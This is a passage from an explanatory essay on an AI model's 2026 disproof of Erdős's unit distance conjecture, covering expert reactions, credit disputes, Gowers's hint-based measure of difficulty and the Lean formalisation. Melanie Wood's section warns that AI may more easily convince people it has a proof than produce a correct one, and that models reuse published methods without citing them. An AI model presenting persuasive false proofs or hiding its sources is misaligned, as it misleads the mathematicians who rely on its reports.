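Wood makes the boldest claim about human ability. She believes that a group with the expertise of the nine, assembled a month earlier and asked to find a counterexample, would have found one in the time the nine spent reading and thinking about the model's solution. She adds that such an effort would never have happened, because without the model's proof nobody had a particular reason to look for a counterexample or assemble such a group, and the experts would have had no reason to join.

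Alon's remark that the AI did what many excellent researchers "tried and failed to do" seems to contradict Wood, but the two are mostly describing different people's work. Bloom thinks it likely that most of the human effort went into trying to prove the upper bound. Those researchers failed to prove a false statement, and their failure is very little evidence of how hard it was to find a counterexample. Alon's remark is therefore good evidence that mathematicians had not neglected the problem, but much weaker evidence against Wood's claim.

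A better objection is that the group in Wood's thought experiment starts with much of the answer. It knows to look for a counterexample, which satisfies Bloom's second condition. It also includes several number theorists, and in May 2026 nobody would have chosen them without already suspecting that the answer lay in number theory. Their presence satisfies the fourth condition and most of the third. The group would still have to find the combination of growing degree and fixed primes. Tsimerman's attempt is the closest thing to a test of whether it could. He had the right aim, general setting and training but did not find the combination. He worked more or less alone and for a short time, so his failure is evidence against Wood's claim but does not refute it.

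Tsimerman himself warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once they have seen it finished, and this applies to an estimate made within two weeks of reading the solution. Sawin also seems less confident than Wood about the remaining steps. He told Gowers that a hint to use fields of increasing degree and prime ideals of bounded norm would have helped a lot, but would probably not have made the rest an exercise.

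Later events are more favourable to Wood. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers*, disproved another famous conjecture, made by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi. It predicts that for any finite set A of real numbers, either the sums of pairs or the products of pairs take almost |A|² different values, where |A| is the size of the set. The counterexamples use integers from number fields whose degree is about log |A|, the same rate of growth as in the unit distance construction. Bloom (2026) explained both results in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* on 31 May, eleven days after OpenAI's announcement. The blogger at Computational Complexity (2026) accepts the sum-product announcement's description of that work as mostly human, and gives the same explanation as for the unit distance problem, that the ideas existed but the right combination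 was hard to find and algebraic number theory is not a standard tool in the area.

This shows that experts could do a great deal with growing degree within weeks of learning that it works, but not that they would have tried it without being told, which is the disputed part of Wood's claim. On the present evidence, her proviso that nobody was going to assemble the group is clearly right. Her prediction that the group would have succeeded in a couple of weeks is a guess, though a reasonable one from someone who knows the field.

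Nobody can now run Wood's experiment on the unit distance problem, because every suitable number theorist has heard the answer, but a company could run it on the next result of this kind. Before publishing a counterexample, it could tell a group of experts only that the conjecture is false, give them two weeks, and compare their results with those of a second group that also gets a hint about the method. For the test to be fair, the organisers would have to choose the experts without using the solution. A survey of unpublished attempts would also help. Wood's view would gain support if Tsimerman was one of very few number theorists who had looked for a counterexample, but it would be hard to maintain if a dozen had spent months on fields of growing degree and given up.

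## What did Alon, Bloom and Wood endorse, and with what reservations?

Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom and Melanie Wood all endorse the proof and think it settles a serious problem. They differ on how much mathematicians learned from it and on what it shows about AI. Alon's comment is almost entirely praise, while Wood's is mostly warnings.

### Alon's praise

In his paper with colleagues, Alon calls the solution "an outstanding achievement". He is surprised that the answer isn't n^(1 + o(1)), and he thinks the construction uses algebraic number theory in an elegant and clever way. He also defends the problem as closely related to number theory and algebraic geometry, though it may look recreational. Alon had no stake in a disproof, since his own 2025 theorem on typical norms was part of the evidence for Erdős's conjecture.

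He also claims, more broadly, that AI tools can change mathematical research dramatically and that it is hard to overestimate their potential impact. He bases this on the new result and some experiments with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, which he admits were brief. That is thin evidence for a forecast about a whole discipline, so the forecast deserves less weight than his judgement of the problem's importance, which draws on a career in the field.

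The forecast has still held up well. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 6 October, in which a model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. There is no known later statement by Alon about the unit distance result, so it is unclear whether he would now go further.

### Bloom's "moderated yes"

Bloom writes that it is "both surprising and impressive" for an AI to solve a problem of this calibre. He was a little less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less surprised again when he saw that the construction was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. He says that a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible".

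A proof would probably have given other mathematicians more to use than a counterexample does. It would have had to deal with every possible arrangement of n points, which would probably have required a powerful new geometric tool or a structural theorem that could be used elsewhere. A counterexample only has to produce one family of arrangements. Bloom expects some people in discrete geometry to be a little disappointed by how little they can learn from this one.

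He does think the disproof shows that constructions from number theory are more useful for such questions than anyone suspected, and that the number theory involved can be very deep. So when he asks whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, he answers "a moderated yes".

Bloom had predicted that number theorists would examine other open problems in discrete geometry over the following months. Within days, by 31 May, he and three colleagues had used similar methods to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. He told New Scientist, in remarks that Smithsonian magazine repeats, that this surprised him because he had thought about the problem quite a bit. He said that knowing something might be possible makes people willing to try harder.

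In his blog post of that date, Bloom writes for himself as he was a month earlier, when he "did not know much algebraic number theory". He explains both counterexamples as versions of the same trick of finding a small advantage and multiplying it by working in many dimensions. His warm-up example compares the number of distinct sums a + b and distinct differences a − b formed from a finite set of numbers. There are usually fewer sums, because a + b equals b + a while a − b and b − a differ. But the set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 sums and only 25 differences.

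Lists of d numbers from this set can be added or subtracted entry by entry, which gives 26^d sums and 25^d differences. For every d, the number of sums is the number of differences raised to the same power, about 1.012. The degree of the number field plays the role of d in the unit distance construction.

This is a reusable method, even if it isn't the geometric tool Bloom had hoped a proof would bring. His own test is whether we learn anything new from an AI-generated proof, and by that test it is clearly more valuable than his May comment suggests.

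His other reservation is about the part people played. He writes that the original proof was "completely valid", but that OpenAI's researchers and the nine mathematicians improved it significantly, and that people still have a vital role in digesting such proofs and exploring their consequences. The sum-product work supports this. His view that counterexamples deserve less credit has become a less useful guide to what AI can do, since Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results of October.

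### Litt's verdict

Daniel Litt calls the disproof the first autonomous AI result that he finds "exciting in itself". Earlier results had interested him as signs of what later systems might do. He says the subject is far from his expertise and leaves a fuller assessment to others.

Litt also told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something, though he guessed that such cases would turn out not to be rare. He explains this luck in his comment in the companion paper. Human mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. A system that tries enough problems can be fairly likely to solve at least one, even if it is unlikely to solve any particular one. The October release,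 with results on roughly 9% of the problems tried, supports his guess that such cases are not rare.

### Wood's warning about false proofs

Wood calls the argument "a beautiful application of number theory to a natural, concrete question". She told Scientific American that any mathematician who hasn't been using the latest models should be surprised, and that the world was quite different from that of December 2025. But she worries about what people will infer from a published success.

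She writes that the result does not show all the times AI has claimed to have a proof and been wrong. Many mathematicians know these failures from personal experience, but other readers don't.

For example, suppose a model attempts 1,000 open problems, proves 10, and writes convincing but false proofs for another 50. If experts check all 60 proofs and the company announces only the 10 correct ones, the public sees no failures. But when a mathematician gets a convincing proof from the same model and has no experts to check it, the chance that it is correct is only one in six.

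Wood goes further and predicts that in many cases AI will find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct argument. She thinks mathematicians are not prepared enough for this. The unit distance proof was correct and short enough for specialists to check, but it still illustrates the selection she describes. OpenAI doesn't say how many wrong proofs its model produced for its collection of Erdős problems. Its chart of success rates covers only the unit distance problem, and a failed attempt there could mean that the model admitted defeat or that it made a plausible mistake.

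Bloom has since raised a similar concern. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, he and Adamczewski describe announced AI solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies publish their successes but not their failures. They respond with a benchmark of 68 open problems, which Bloom picked from 652 for interest and difficulty. Each AI gets $300 per problem and must write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

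The benchmark supplies the missing denominator for those five systems at that budget. Lean rejects false proofs however persuasive they are, so the scores don't measure how often a model writes a persuasive false proof in ordinary prose, which is the rate Wood's warning depends on.

The October release doesn't supply it either. By 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. That is a low failure rate, but it covers only the proofs that the company chose to publish, not the model's answers to the other 3,600 or so problems.

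### What OpenAI quoted

The main text of OpenAI's announcement quotes Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Bloom, and does not mention Wood or Litt. The announcement also has a panel of four quotations, which opens with Alon. The other three are probably from Gowers, Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman, since a summary of the post names them and Alon as the outside mathematicians.

OpenAI's excerpt from Alon represents him fairly. It replaces his remark that the problem is more than recreational with an ellipsis and stops before his forecast about mathematical research, so it leaves out some of his strongest praise.

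The selection from Bloom is more revealing. His comment ends with four consecutive paragraphs on the value of the result:

| Subject of the paragraph | In the announcement? |
|---|---|
| The "moderated yes" and the reach of number theory | Yes |
| Disappointment that there are no new geometric tools | No |
| Human improvements to the proof | No |
| Similar successes to come in other areas | Yes |

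OpenAI also left out his account of how his surprise faded, and it included nothing equivalent to the paragraph about disappointment. It did cover the human contribution in its own words, saying that the companion paper gives a much richer picture than the original solution and that expertise will become more valuable.

The announcement also doesn't discuss Wood's two main concerns, false proofs and missing credit. It says that the ideas behind the towers were well known to number theorists and names Golod and Shafarevich, but not the more recent authors whom the nine credit in their abstract.

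The quotations in OpenAI's announcement are accurate, and it links to the companion paper, which contains the rest of the experts' remarks. Companies usually choose favourable quotations. Still, people who read only the announcement would think the experts were more uniformly enthusiastic than they were, and would miss Wood's advice on how to read such announcements.

### The dispute over credit

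Wood also complains that "Chat GPT's paper" did not appropriately reference closely related ideas already in the literature. She argues that when a human author omits such work, colleagues assume the author didn't know about it and had the ideas independently, because professional norms require people to cite whatever influenced them. Colleagues can't assume this about a model that is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work.

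She told Scientific American more sharply that for a human who knew the results, leaving them out "would be professional malpractice". That standard has no obvious equivalent for a model, and she was not accusing anyone at OpenAI of malpractice.

The complaint does not apply equally to the final response and the exposition in OpenAI's paper, because the two treat earlier work very differently.

| Earlier work | Final response | OpenAI's exposition |
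|---|---|---|
| Golod and Shafarevich on infinite towers | Named, without a reference | Cited |
| Shafarevich's bound on relations | Named, without a reference | Cited |
| Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on forcing primes to split | Not named | Cited |
| Ellenberg and Venkatesh on the pigeonhole argument | Not named | Not cited |
| Lenstra, and Litsyn and Tsfasman, on lattices from towers | Not named | Not cited |

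The final response calls the Golod–Shafarevich argument "standard", so it doesn't present the tower as a new invention. But it cites no papers, so a reader can't tell where to find the method, though the prompt didn't require references.

Remark 3.1 of the exposition traces the construction to a method that Hajir and Maire published in 2001. It traces the step that makes the chosen primes split to the mechanism that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna developed further in 2021. The introduction also names the Hajir–Maire method. The published paper therefore gives the credit that Wood wanted for the tower but not for the pigeonhole argument, and its list of 30 references omits Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

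It is unclear whether OpenAI added the references because of Wood's complaint. OpenAI says in the paper only that people added them "afterward", meaning after the model had produced its solution. Remark 3.1 was already in the version of 20 May, the day the complaint became public, so OpenAI did not add it in response to public criticism. But Wood could have complained privately during the checking. OpenAI also mentions in the paper that outside mathematicians had already simplified the argument, so it revised the text after hearing from the nine. Wood told Scientific American that ideas "weren't credited", and her past tense would also fit a draft without the remark. But she could equally have meant Ellenberg and Venkatesh, whom OpenAI still doesn't cite. Only the draft that the nine received could settle this, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

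Some of the omissions are more serious than others. Alon and colleagues say that mathematicians widely use this kind of consequence of the Golod–Shafarevich theorem, and experts often mention such standard facts without a reference. They also say that many details of the Ellenberg–Venkatesh argument differ from the new one, and their abstract attributes the ideas to earlier authors "at least in retrospect". If a human had written the final response, a referee would probably have asked for more references rather than alleged misconduct.

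Wood's underlying point still holds. One can ask a human author what they had read. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training data, and its rewritten chain of thought is a poor substitute. The closing pages, where the model settles on the towers it used, mention Golod and Shafarevich but not Hajir, Maire or Ramakrishna. That doesn't show the model worked independently of them, because a model can use a method from its training data without recalling the source, and the editors may have removed names.

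Adamczewski and Bloom use the term "contamination" when a solution was already in the literature to some degree. At one extreme, a model reproduces a known proof; further along, it recombines known techniques in ways that can count as real research. The unit distance proof is well towards the research end, while OpenAI's claim of October 2025 was at the opposite end. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, like Weil, deleted a post about the October claim.

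Victor Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had in mind, when they wrote their papers, that an AI might use them to derive headline results with large financial implications. He also asks whether mathematicians who put their work online for free want it to be free for AI as well. Better citations wouldn't answer these questions. Any human reader could have used the same published method and would only have had to cite it. But a company can now draw on nearly the whole literature at once and profit from what it produces, and mathematicians never agreed to terms for that.

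Others made similar complaints. In *First Proof*, an earlier test with ten research problems, two AI systems solved the tenth problem with a published technique that the problem's proposer had not used, and neither cited a source for it. The proposer, who describes this in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, took notice because the two solutions were so alike. The Washington Post (2026) reported in June that many mathematicians were intrigued by the technology but sceptical of it, partly because it often doesn't cite the sources of its ideas.

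In August a mathematician published *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, which considers whether the company was careless or the model has absorbed the literature so thoroughly that OpenAI can't find the right citations. The mathematician had received no reply from the company by 16 August. The unit distance paper suggests that the second explanation is incomplete, since people at OpenAI found the Hajir–Maire papers within about two weeks.

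Wood ended her May comment by urging mathematicians to plan how to keep their work correct, acknowledge earlier ideas and preserve human understanding. She took on part of that work in September, when she joined eight other mathematicians in an unpaid advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton (The Harvard Crimson, *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026). The group offers advice to any AI company that wants it, and its immediate task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large batch of new results.

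The group's first advice was stricter than anything Wood had written in May. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) reports that the group began its initial statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. The unit distance proof came from such a test. The association, which is harshly critical of OpenAI, accuses the company of ignoring this advice when it published the October results. A joint statement by nine people may not match Wood's view in every detail, but her position seems to have hardened, from asking mathematicians to prepare for such results to asking companies to change how they produce them.

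## What did Gowers say about the Annals of Mathematics?

Tim Gowers writes in the paper by Alon and colleagues that if a human had submitted the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics* and an editor had asked him for "a quick opinion", he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation". He adds that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard.

Many mathematicians regard the *Annals*, which Princeton University publishes with the Institute for Advanced Study, as the leading mathematics journal. It accepts short proofs if the problem is important enough. Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which Daniel Litt compares with the disproof, takes up seven pages of a 2019 issue. A three-page argument about a famous problem would therefore not have been too short for the journal.

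### What a quick opinion covers

Editors of selective mathematics journals often ask one or two experts for a quick opinion before they look for a referee. These experts assume that the proof is correct and say whether the theorem is important enough for the journal. If they are enthusiastic, a referee reads the proof line by line, which can take many months. A paper can get excellent quick opinions and still be rejected because the referee finds a gap.

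Gowers was well qualified to give a quick opinion, but by his own account he was not qualified to check the number theory. The Decoder drops the words "quick opinion" and reports that he would have accepted the work for the *Annals*, which makes him sound like a referee who had approved the proof.

Jacob Tsimerman writes that he "would accept it for any journal without hesitation", and he doesn't limit this to a quick opinion or to a human author. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in July he received a Fields Medal and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He gave his verdict two months before that announcement, and Gowers, who has never worked for the company, reached a similar one.

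### Has a journal published it?

OpenAI's paper, the companion paper and Will Sawin's paper on the exponent are all free to read online. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that a journal has accepted any of them, or that anyone has submitted OpenAI's paper to one. We can infer little about their quality from this, because refereeing at a leading mathematics journal often takes a year or more.

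Submitting OpenAI's paper to a journal would also raise a problem that Gowers avoids by imagining a human author. Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which has held since 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, though authors may use one if they disclose it. OpenAI's paper lists only the company as its author, so a journal with this rule would probably want some people to sign it and answer for any mistakes. Those people would have to say that the main idea was not theirs, and mathematics has no settled custom for that.

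By May, Gowers had asked whether AI-produced results belong in journals, on preprint servers or in a new repository, according to abvx's *AI Has Reached Research Mathematics*. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that in August OpenAI acknowledged concerns about attribution and about who is accountable for correctness. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to rely less on publication records and to develop new forms of publication.

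### The evening he thought the conjecture was true

Gowers had already raised his estimate of AI's mathematical ability that month. On 8 May, in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), he wrote that the model had produced "a piece of PhD-level research in an hour or so" without serious mathematical help from him. Sébastien Bubeck's video call about the unit distance problem came soon afterwards, perhaps on the same day. An *Annals* paper must meet a much higher standard than a PhD thesis, so Gowers had to raise his estimate again.

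On the call, Gowers misunderstood Bubeck and thought that the model had *proved* the upper bound n^(1 + o(1)). He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world, thinking that if AI could find a proof like that, it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". The email next morning made clear that the model had disproved the conjecture, which he says "came as a big relief".

His reason involves Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on the number of different distances among n points. They brought new and unexpected tools into the field, which other mathematicians used to solve many more problems. The tools didn't settle the unit distance conjecture, so a proof seemed to require another major idea, and Gowers would have found it disturbing for a machine to have one. He could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, without "deep insight".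 He adds that he isn't claiming this is what happened.

Gowers's relief is consistent with his recommendation. His relief was about the abilities the model must have had to find the counterexample. But journal editors judge the theorem and the quality of the argument, and they would publish a lucky discovery as readily as a hard-won one.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

To compare those abilities with human ones, Gowers needs a measure of how hard a proof is to find. He suggests one that came up in discussions with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri, and calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The ordinary Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gowers's version is the length, in bits, of the shortest sequence of hints from which experts could rebuild the proof. Anything the experts already know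 or can easily work out adds nothing to the length.

Counting bits alone is unsatisfactory, because experts who don't have the hint can guess it. There are only 2^k possible hints of k bits, and they could try every one. Gowers therefore changes the measure to something like

2^k + t,

where t is the time the experts need to finish the proof once they have the right hint. Suppose that trying a hint takes an hour. A proof that requires 5 bits of hint and then 100 hours of work has a cost of 32 + 100 = 132 hours. With 15 bits of hint and the same 100 hours, the cost is 32,868 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. Lengthening a hint by one bit adds 2^k to the cost, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than that in t.

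Gowers admits that the formula is still too simple, because it leaves out the time experts spend exploring wrong hints. If they need 100 hours to tell that a 5-bit hint is useless, trying all 32 possible hints takes up to 3,200 hours. This matters for the unit distance problem because Tsimerman complained that every way of setting up the construction takes a long time to test.

A short hint can also provide a lot of information if it is surprising. Learning which of two equally likely answers is right gives one bit. But if experts give the conjecture only a 10% chance of being false, learning that it is false gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and at 1% it gives about 6.6. Gowers gives no figures, but he says that his own probability that the conjecture was false was quite low, so the hint should count for more than one bit.

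He then tries to write the hint sequence for this proof:

| Hint | Why it might be short | What it leaves to do |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a counterexample | The only alternative is to look for a proof | Find a construction to start from |
| Take the best known construction and generalise it | Mathematicians use this move all the time | Choose the number fields and decide what should vary |
| Use number fields of increasing degree, with prime ideals of bounded norm | Number fields are already under discussion by this stage | Find suitable fields and control the losses |

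The third hint is Sawin's suggestion. Gowers thinks half of it could be a standard instruction to try a "non-uniform version", which here would mean letting the field change as n grows. For the towers, a general hint to look in the literature might be enough. He concludes that the whole sequence of hints is probably fairly short, even after allowing for surprise.

The second hint helps less than it seems to, because the most natural generalisation keeps the field fixed, and Sawin's calculation shows that this only gives Erdős's bound again. Most of the information is therefore in the third hint. The length also depends on who the experts are. A specialist in discrete geometry who had never met a class field tower would need much more than an instruction to look it up. Melanie Wood claims that a group like the nine would have found the counterexample, which implies that the first hint is enough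 for the right experts. Sawin doubts that even all three hints are enough.

Gowers guesses that Guth and Katz's proof would need quite a bit longer sequence of hints, because it involved several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. The original question is about points in the plane, but they studied lines in three-dimensional space and used polynomials to cut that space into cells. If he is right, his relief is justified, and AI would have an advantage on problems whose solutions need wide knowledge and a lot of patience but only a few hints.

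Gowers says he is "speculating wildly", and a fair comparison is hard to make. György Elekes and Micha Sharir had worked out how to turn the distance problem into one about lines, so the number of hints depends on whether the experts have read their work. It is also too late to run the experiment with Guth and Katz's proof, because specialists have known it for years and it is almost certainly in current models' training data.

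### OpenAI's success-rate chart

OpenAI's success-rate chart, made after it verified the first proof, gives some evidence of how easily models find the unit distance proof. The internal model did best with the largest computing budget, succeeding about half the time according to Understanding AI's reading of the chart.

A success rate of about one half at the largest budget is very high for an eighty-year-old open problem, and it rules out a one-in-a-thousand fluke. At least one of two independent attempts at that budget would succeed about three times in four, and at least one of five would succeed about 97% of the time. The model may still have been lucky within an attempt, since it could have tried many ideas before one worked.

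Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, also concludes from the shape of the curve that reasoning for longer helps more than making repeated attempts. If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, two independent attempts succeed 9.75% of the time, and a single attempt of twice the length should do better. One explanation is that the model can build on its failures during a long attempt, as it seems to have done when it returned to split primes after giving them up. Another is that short attempts end before the model can finish the proof. In Gowers's terms, an attempt with a budget smaller than t cannot succeed even if it starts with the right hint. The curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

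It also can't show how good the model is at mathematics in general. OpenAI chose the problem for this test because the model had already solved it, so the success rate on the other Erdős problems in its collection could be far lower. The company doesn't say how many attempts it made at each budget, or how it decided which were correct, in the text of its announcement.

Rybin also estimates what the solution cost. He assumes that OpenAI's rewritten notes are one-twentieth as long as the originals, which would make the originals about 2,400 pages, or at most two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At $50 per million tokens, the highest raw computing cost he knows of, that comes to $100. At the price OpenAI charges customers for GPT-5.5 Pro, it would be $540. The factor of twenty is a guess, and the estimate excludes failed attempts, the other problems and the cost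 of training the model. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, the cost is small compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

This affects how one should read 2^k + t. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit hints, and no mathematician would make 1,024 serious attempts at one problem, so a proof that needs such a hint is almost out of reach for a person. At $100 per attempt, a company could have a model try every hint for about $100,000, though it would still have to recognise the successful attempt.

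### Xiao Ma's small hint

Understanding AI reports that soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint. GPT-5.5 was already available to the public, so people outside OpenAI had a model that could complete most of the argument, and nobody had noticed.

The result supports Gowers's view that the hint sequence is short, at least for a solver with a model's knowledge. How strongly depends on the hint, which Understanding AI doesn't quote. "The conjecture is false" would give away very little, while "use a class field tower with a fixed split prime" would give away most of the proof. Ma also chose the hint when the solution was already public. In April he would have had to guess which hint to give, and 2^k is supposed to measure how much guessing that takes. The experiment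 therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could have solved the problem without help.

A better test would be to give several models the same graded series of hints and record how often each one succeeds. Gowers (2026) proposes something similar in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, a post of 12 August. He would shield less powerful models from part of the mathematical literature and see which problems they solve from a carefully designed collection. Without the shielding, he points out, nobody can tell whether a model produced a deep idea itself or found one that a human had already published.

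### How his forecast has turned out

At the end of his comment in May, Gowers wrote that he expected no plateau in AI mathematics. He thought AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would find "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". He assumed that models would keep getting cheaper to run, since otherwise solving many problems might cost too much. He thought that even if progress stopped, people would probably find it very difficult to compete with AI at solving problems.

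Events proved him right about the plateau within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. According to the conjecture, if no single link holds two parts of a network together, one can always choose closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. The proof has to cover every such network, so the model could not have succeeded by happening on one good example. The prompt told the model not to give up, which in Gowers's terms is a hint of almost no length.

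In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was a lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers, which measure how many points one can join to one another with lines of k colours before a triangle of a single colour must appear. Gowers had worked on this problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) calls that a turning point and adds that AI can now solve some real research problems from a single prompt, including ones she had tried without success.

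In his August post, Gowers notes that the most famous AI results were almost all examples or counterexamples. He says models could also prove hard general statements, but their best theorems were mostly not at the level of their best counterexamples. He also says experts tended to be amazed at first, then look more closely and decide that "with the right small hint" a suitable human could have found the solution quite easily. In May he had predicted that this sort of explanation would soon become hard to maintain, but three months later it was still common.

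Gowers suspected that models lacked a "nose", his term for the ability to sense which approaches are worth pursuing and drop the others early. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often told him that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first but less so after five reductions without obvious progress. Published proofs don't help models much with this, because they leave out the dead ends. Still, he expected models to acquire a nose fairly soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* rightly objects to press coverage that treated him as a sceptic.

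Gowers also said he would accept that models had overcome this limitation if an AI proof surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That problem asks how many points one can choose in a certain finite space without any three lying on a line. The solution gave a far better bound than earlier ones, using a method unlike anything he had considered. This is a stricter standard than that of the *Annals*, which he thought the unit distance proof met even though it did not surprise him in this way.

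By September Gowers was writing more bluntly about what models could do. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that they can "clearly" prove interesting theorems without the insights his own group had been looking for. The group had hoped to teach computers to prove theorems by understanding how people do it, and has now lost one of its main motivations. He had bet on rapid progress, but its speed surprised the group, so he seems to have underestimated it. He also says that OpenAI has never paid him, though it has given him free, early access to models. The companion paper leaves open a question about the nine mathematicians' independence, and his statement answers it in his own case.

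Gowers declined to sign the letter from 25 Fields medallists, which Tao (2026) published on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The letter acknowledges that models can solve major open problems in many fields, but describes problem-solving as only a means to understanding. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he objects to treating this view of problem-solving as right for everyone, since many mathematicians, including him, care first about solving problems.

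In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, along with a Lean version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures in analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension.

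The explanations that mathematicians gave for the unit distance result don't fit the proof of the local smoothing conjecture well. Specialists believed the conjecture and had spent decades trying to prove it, so they had been working toward the right answer. Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved only its lowest-dimensional case, in a paper the *Annals* published in 2020. The general proof is therefore strong evidence that Gowers won the second half of his bet as well. Whether it also passes his cap-set test depends on how much its method surprises people who know the field, and he is not known to have commented publicly on that.

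## How has the result been checked and improved since?

By the end of June 2026, the whole disproof had been formally verified in Lean, including the older theorems it relies on. Mathematicians had also found a one-page disproof of the exact bound that Erdős wrote down in 1946, and had raised the exponent gain from 10^−38 to about 0.036.

### The first Lean proofs

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, helps maintain mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. He describes the first computer checks in a blog post of 20 July, Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). He had turned to Lean nine years earlier, when he stopped trusting many mathematicians on technical details. OpenAI's announcement came with testimonies from mathematicians "many of whom I knew and a few of whom I trusted", he writes. His first question was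 whether anyone had put the counterexample into Lean, and nobody had.

Six days later, Michael Freedman told him that a computer had now done it. Freedman, a Fields medallist, is chief science officer of Logical Intelligence, whose Aleph Prover system translates written proofs into Lean. According to the company's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), the Lean proof has 33,087 lines. The company reduced its unproved assumptions from about 30 to two: the Golod–Shafarevich inequality and Shafarevich's bound on the number of relations, which together show that the tower never ends.

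The Lean proof shows that the unit distance conjecture is false if the two theorems it assumes are true exactly as written in the file. Lean has checked everything else, including the geometry, the pigeonhole argument and the constants, where a new proof is most likely to go wrong. Both theorems date from the 1960s and have textbook proofs, so few mathematicians would doubt them.

The wording of the assumptions is a bigger risk, because Lean accepts them without proof. For example, the final response states the Golod–Shafarevich inequality without the word "nontrivial". Readers can correct this slip themselves, but entering the statement in Lean as an assumption would introduce a contradiction. Lean would then accept a proof of any statement, including Erdős's conjecture, because anything follows from a contradiction. Aleph Prover's final version includes the word.

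Buzzard found errors in Aleph Prover's first statements of the assumed theorems, though Logical Intelligence doesn't say what they were. A second run corrected them, and other mathematicians reviewed the result. The company also ran Comparator, which rechecks a proof with two independent versions of Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step. Comparator confirmed that the file proves the stated theorem and has no hidden assumptions.

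Theo, the system built by Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, produced a shorter version of 14,831 lines. It assumes the same two theorems, in this case because Theo's developers think a Lean version should prove a paper's own results and assume the ones it cites. Their reason is that referees don't usually recheck every cited theorem either. Someone else can later replace an assumption with a proof.

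### The complete proof

Buzzard calls the assumed number theory the elephant in the room, because its proof takes more than 100 pages. The Golod–Shafarevich inequality has a fairly short proof, and most of the length comes from Shafarevich's bound, which relies on global class field theory. When Buzzard ran a summer school in 2025 on formalizing class field theory in Lean, the global part "seemed like a fantasy".

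On 26 June Boris Alexeev announced a Lean proof with no assumptions beyond the standard axioms of mathematics. Alexeev works at OpenAI and had once suggested to Jacob Tsimerman that he look for a counterexample. He used OpenAI's model Sol, which generated 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, has about 2.3 million lines, which took people nine years to write. Buzzard found some of Sol's code horrible and some of it decent. He ran it in a sandbox, because a Lean file can execute arbitrary commands, and confirmed that it proved hard theorems about number fields.

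The code is public in *Erdos90*, a GitHub repository under the username plby that appears to be Alexeev's. It contains the proof as the model wrote it and a version for lean-eval, a public set of formal challenge problems. Morrison had posed the lean-eval problem in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, which asks for a fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. The problem was still unsolved on 12 June, two weeks before Alexeev's announcement, so the two older theorems seem to have been the last obstacle.

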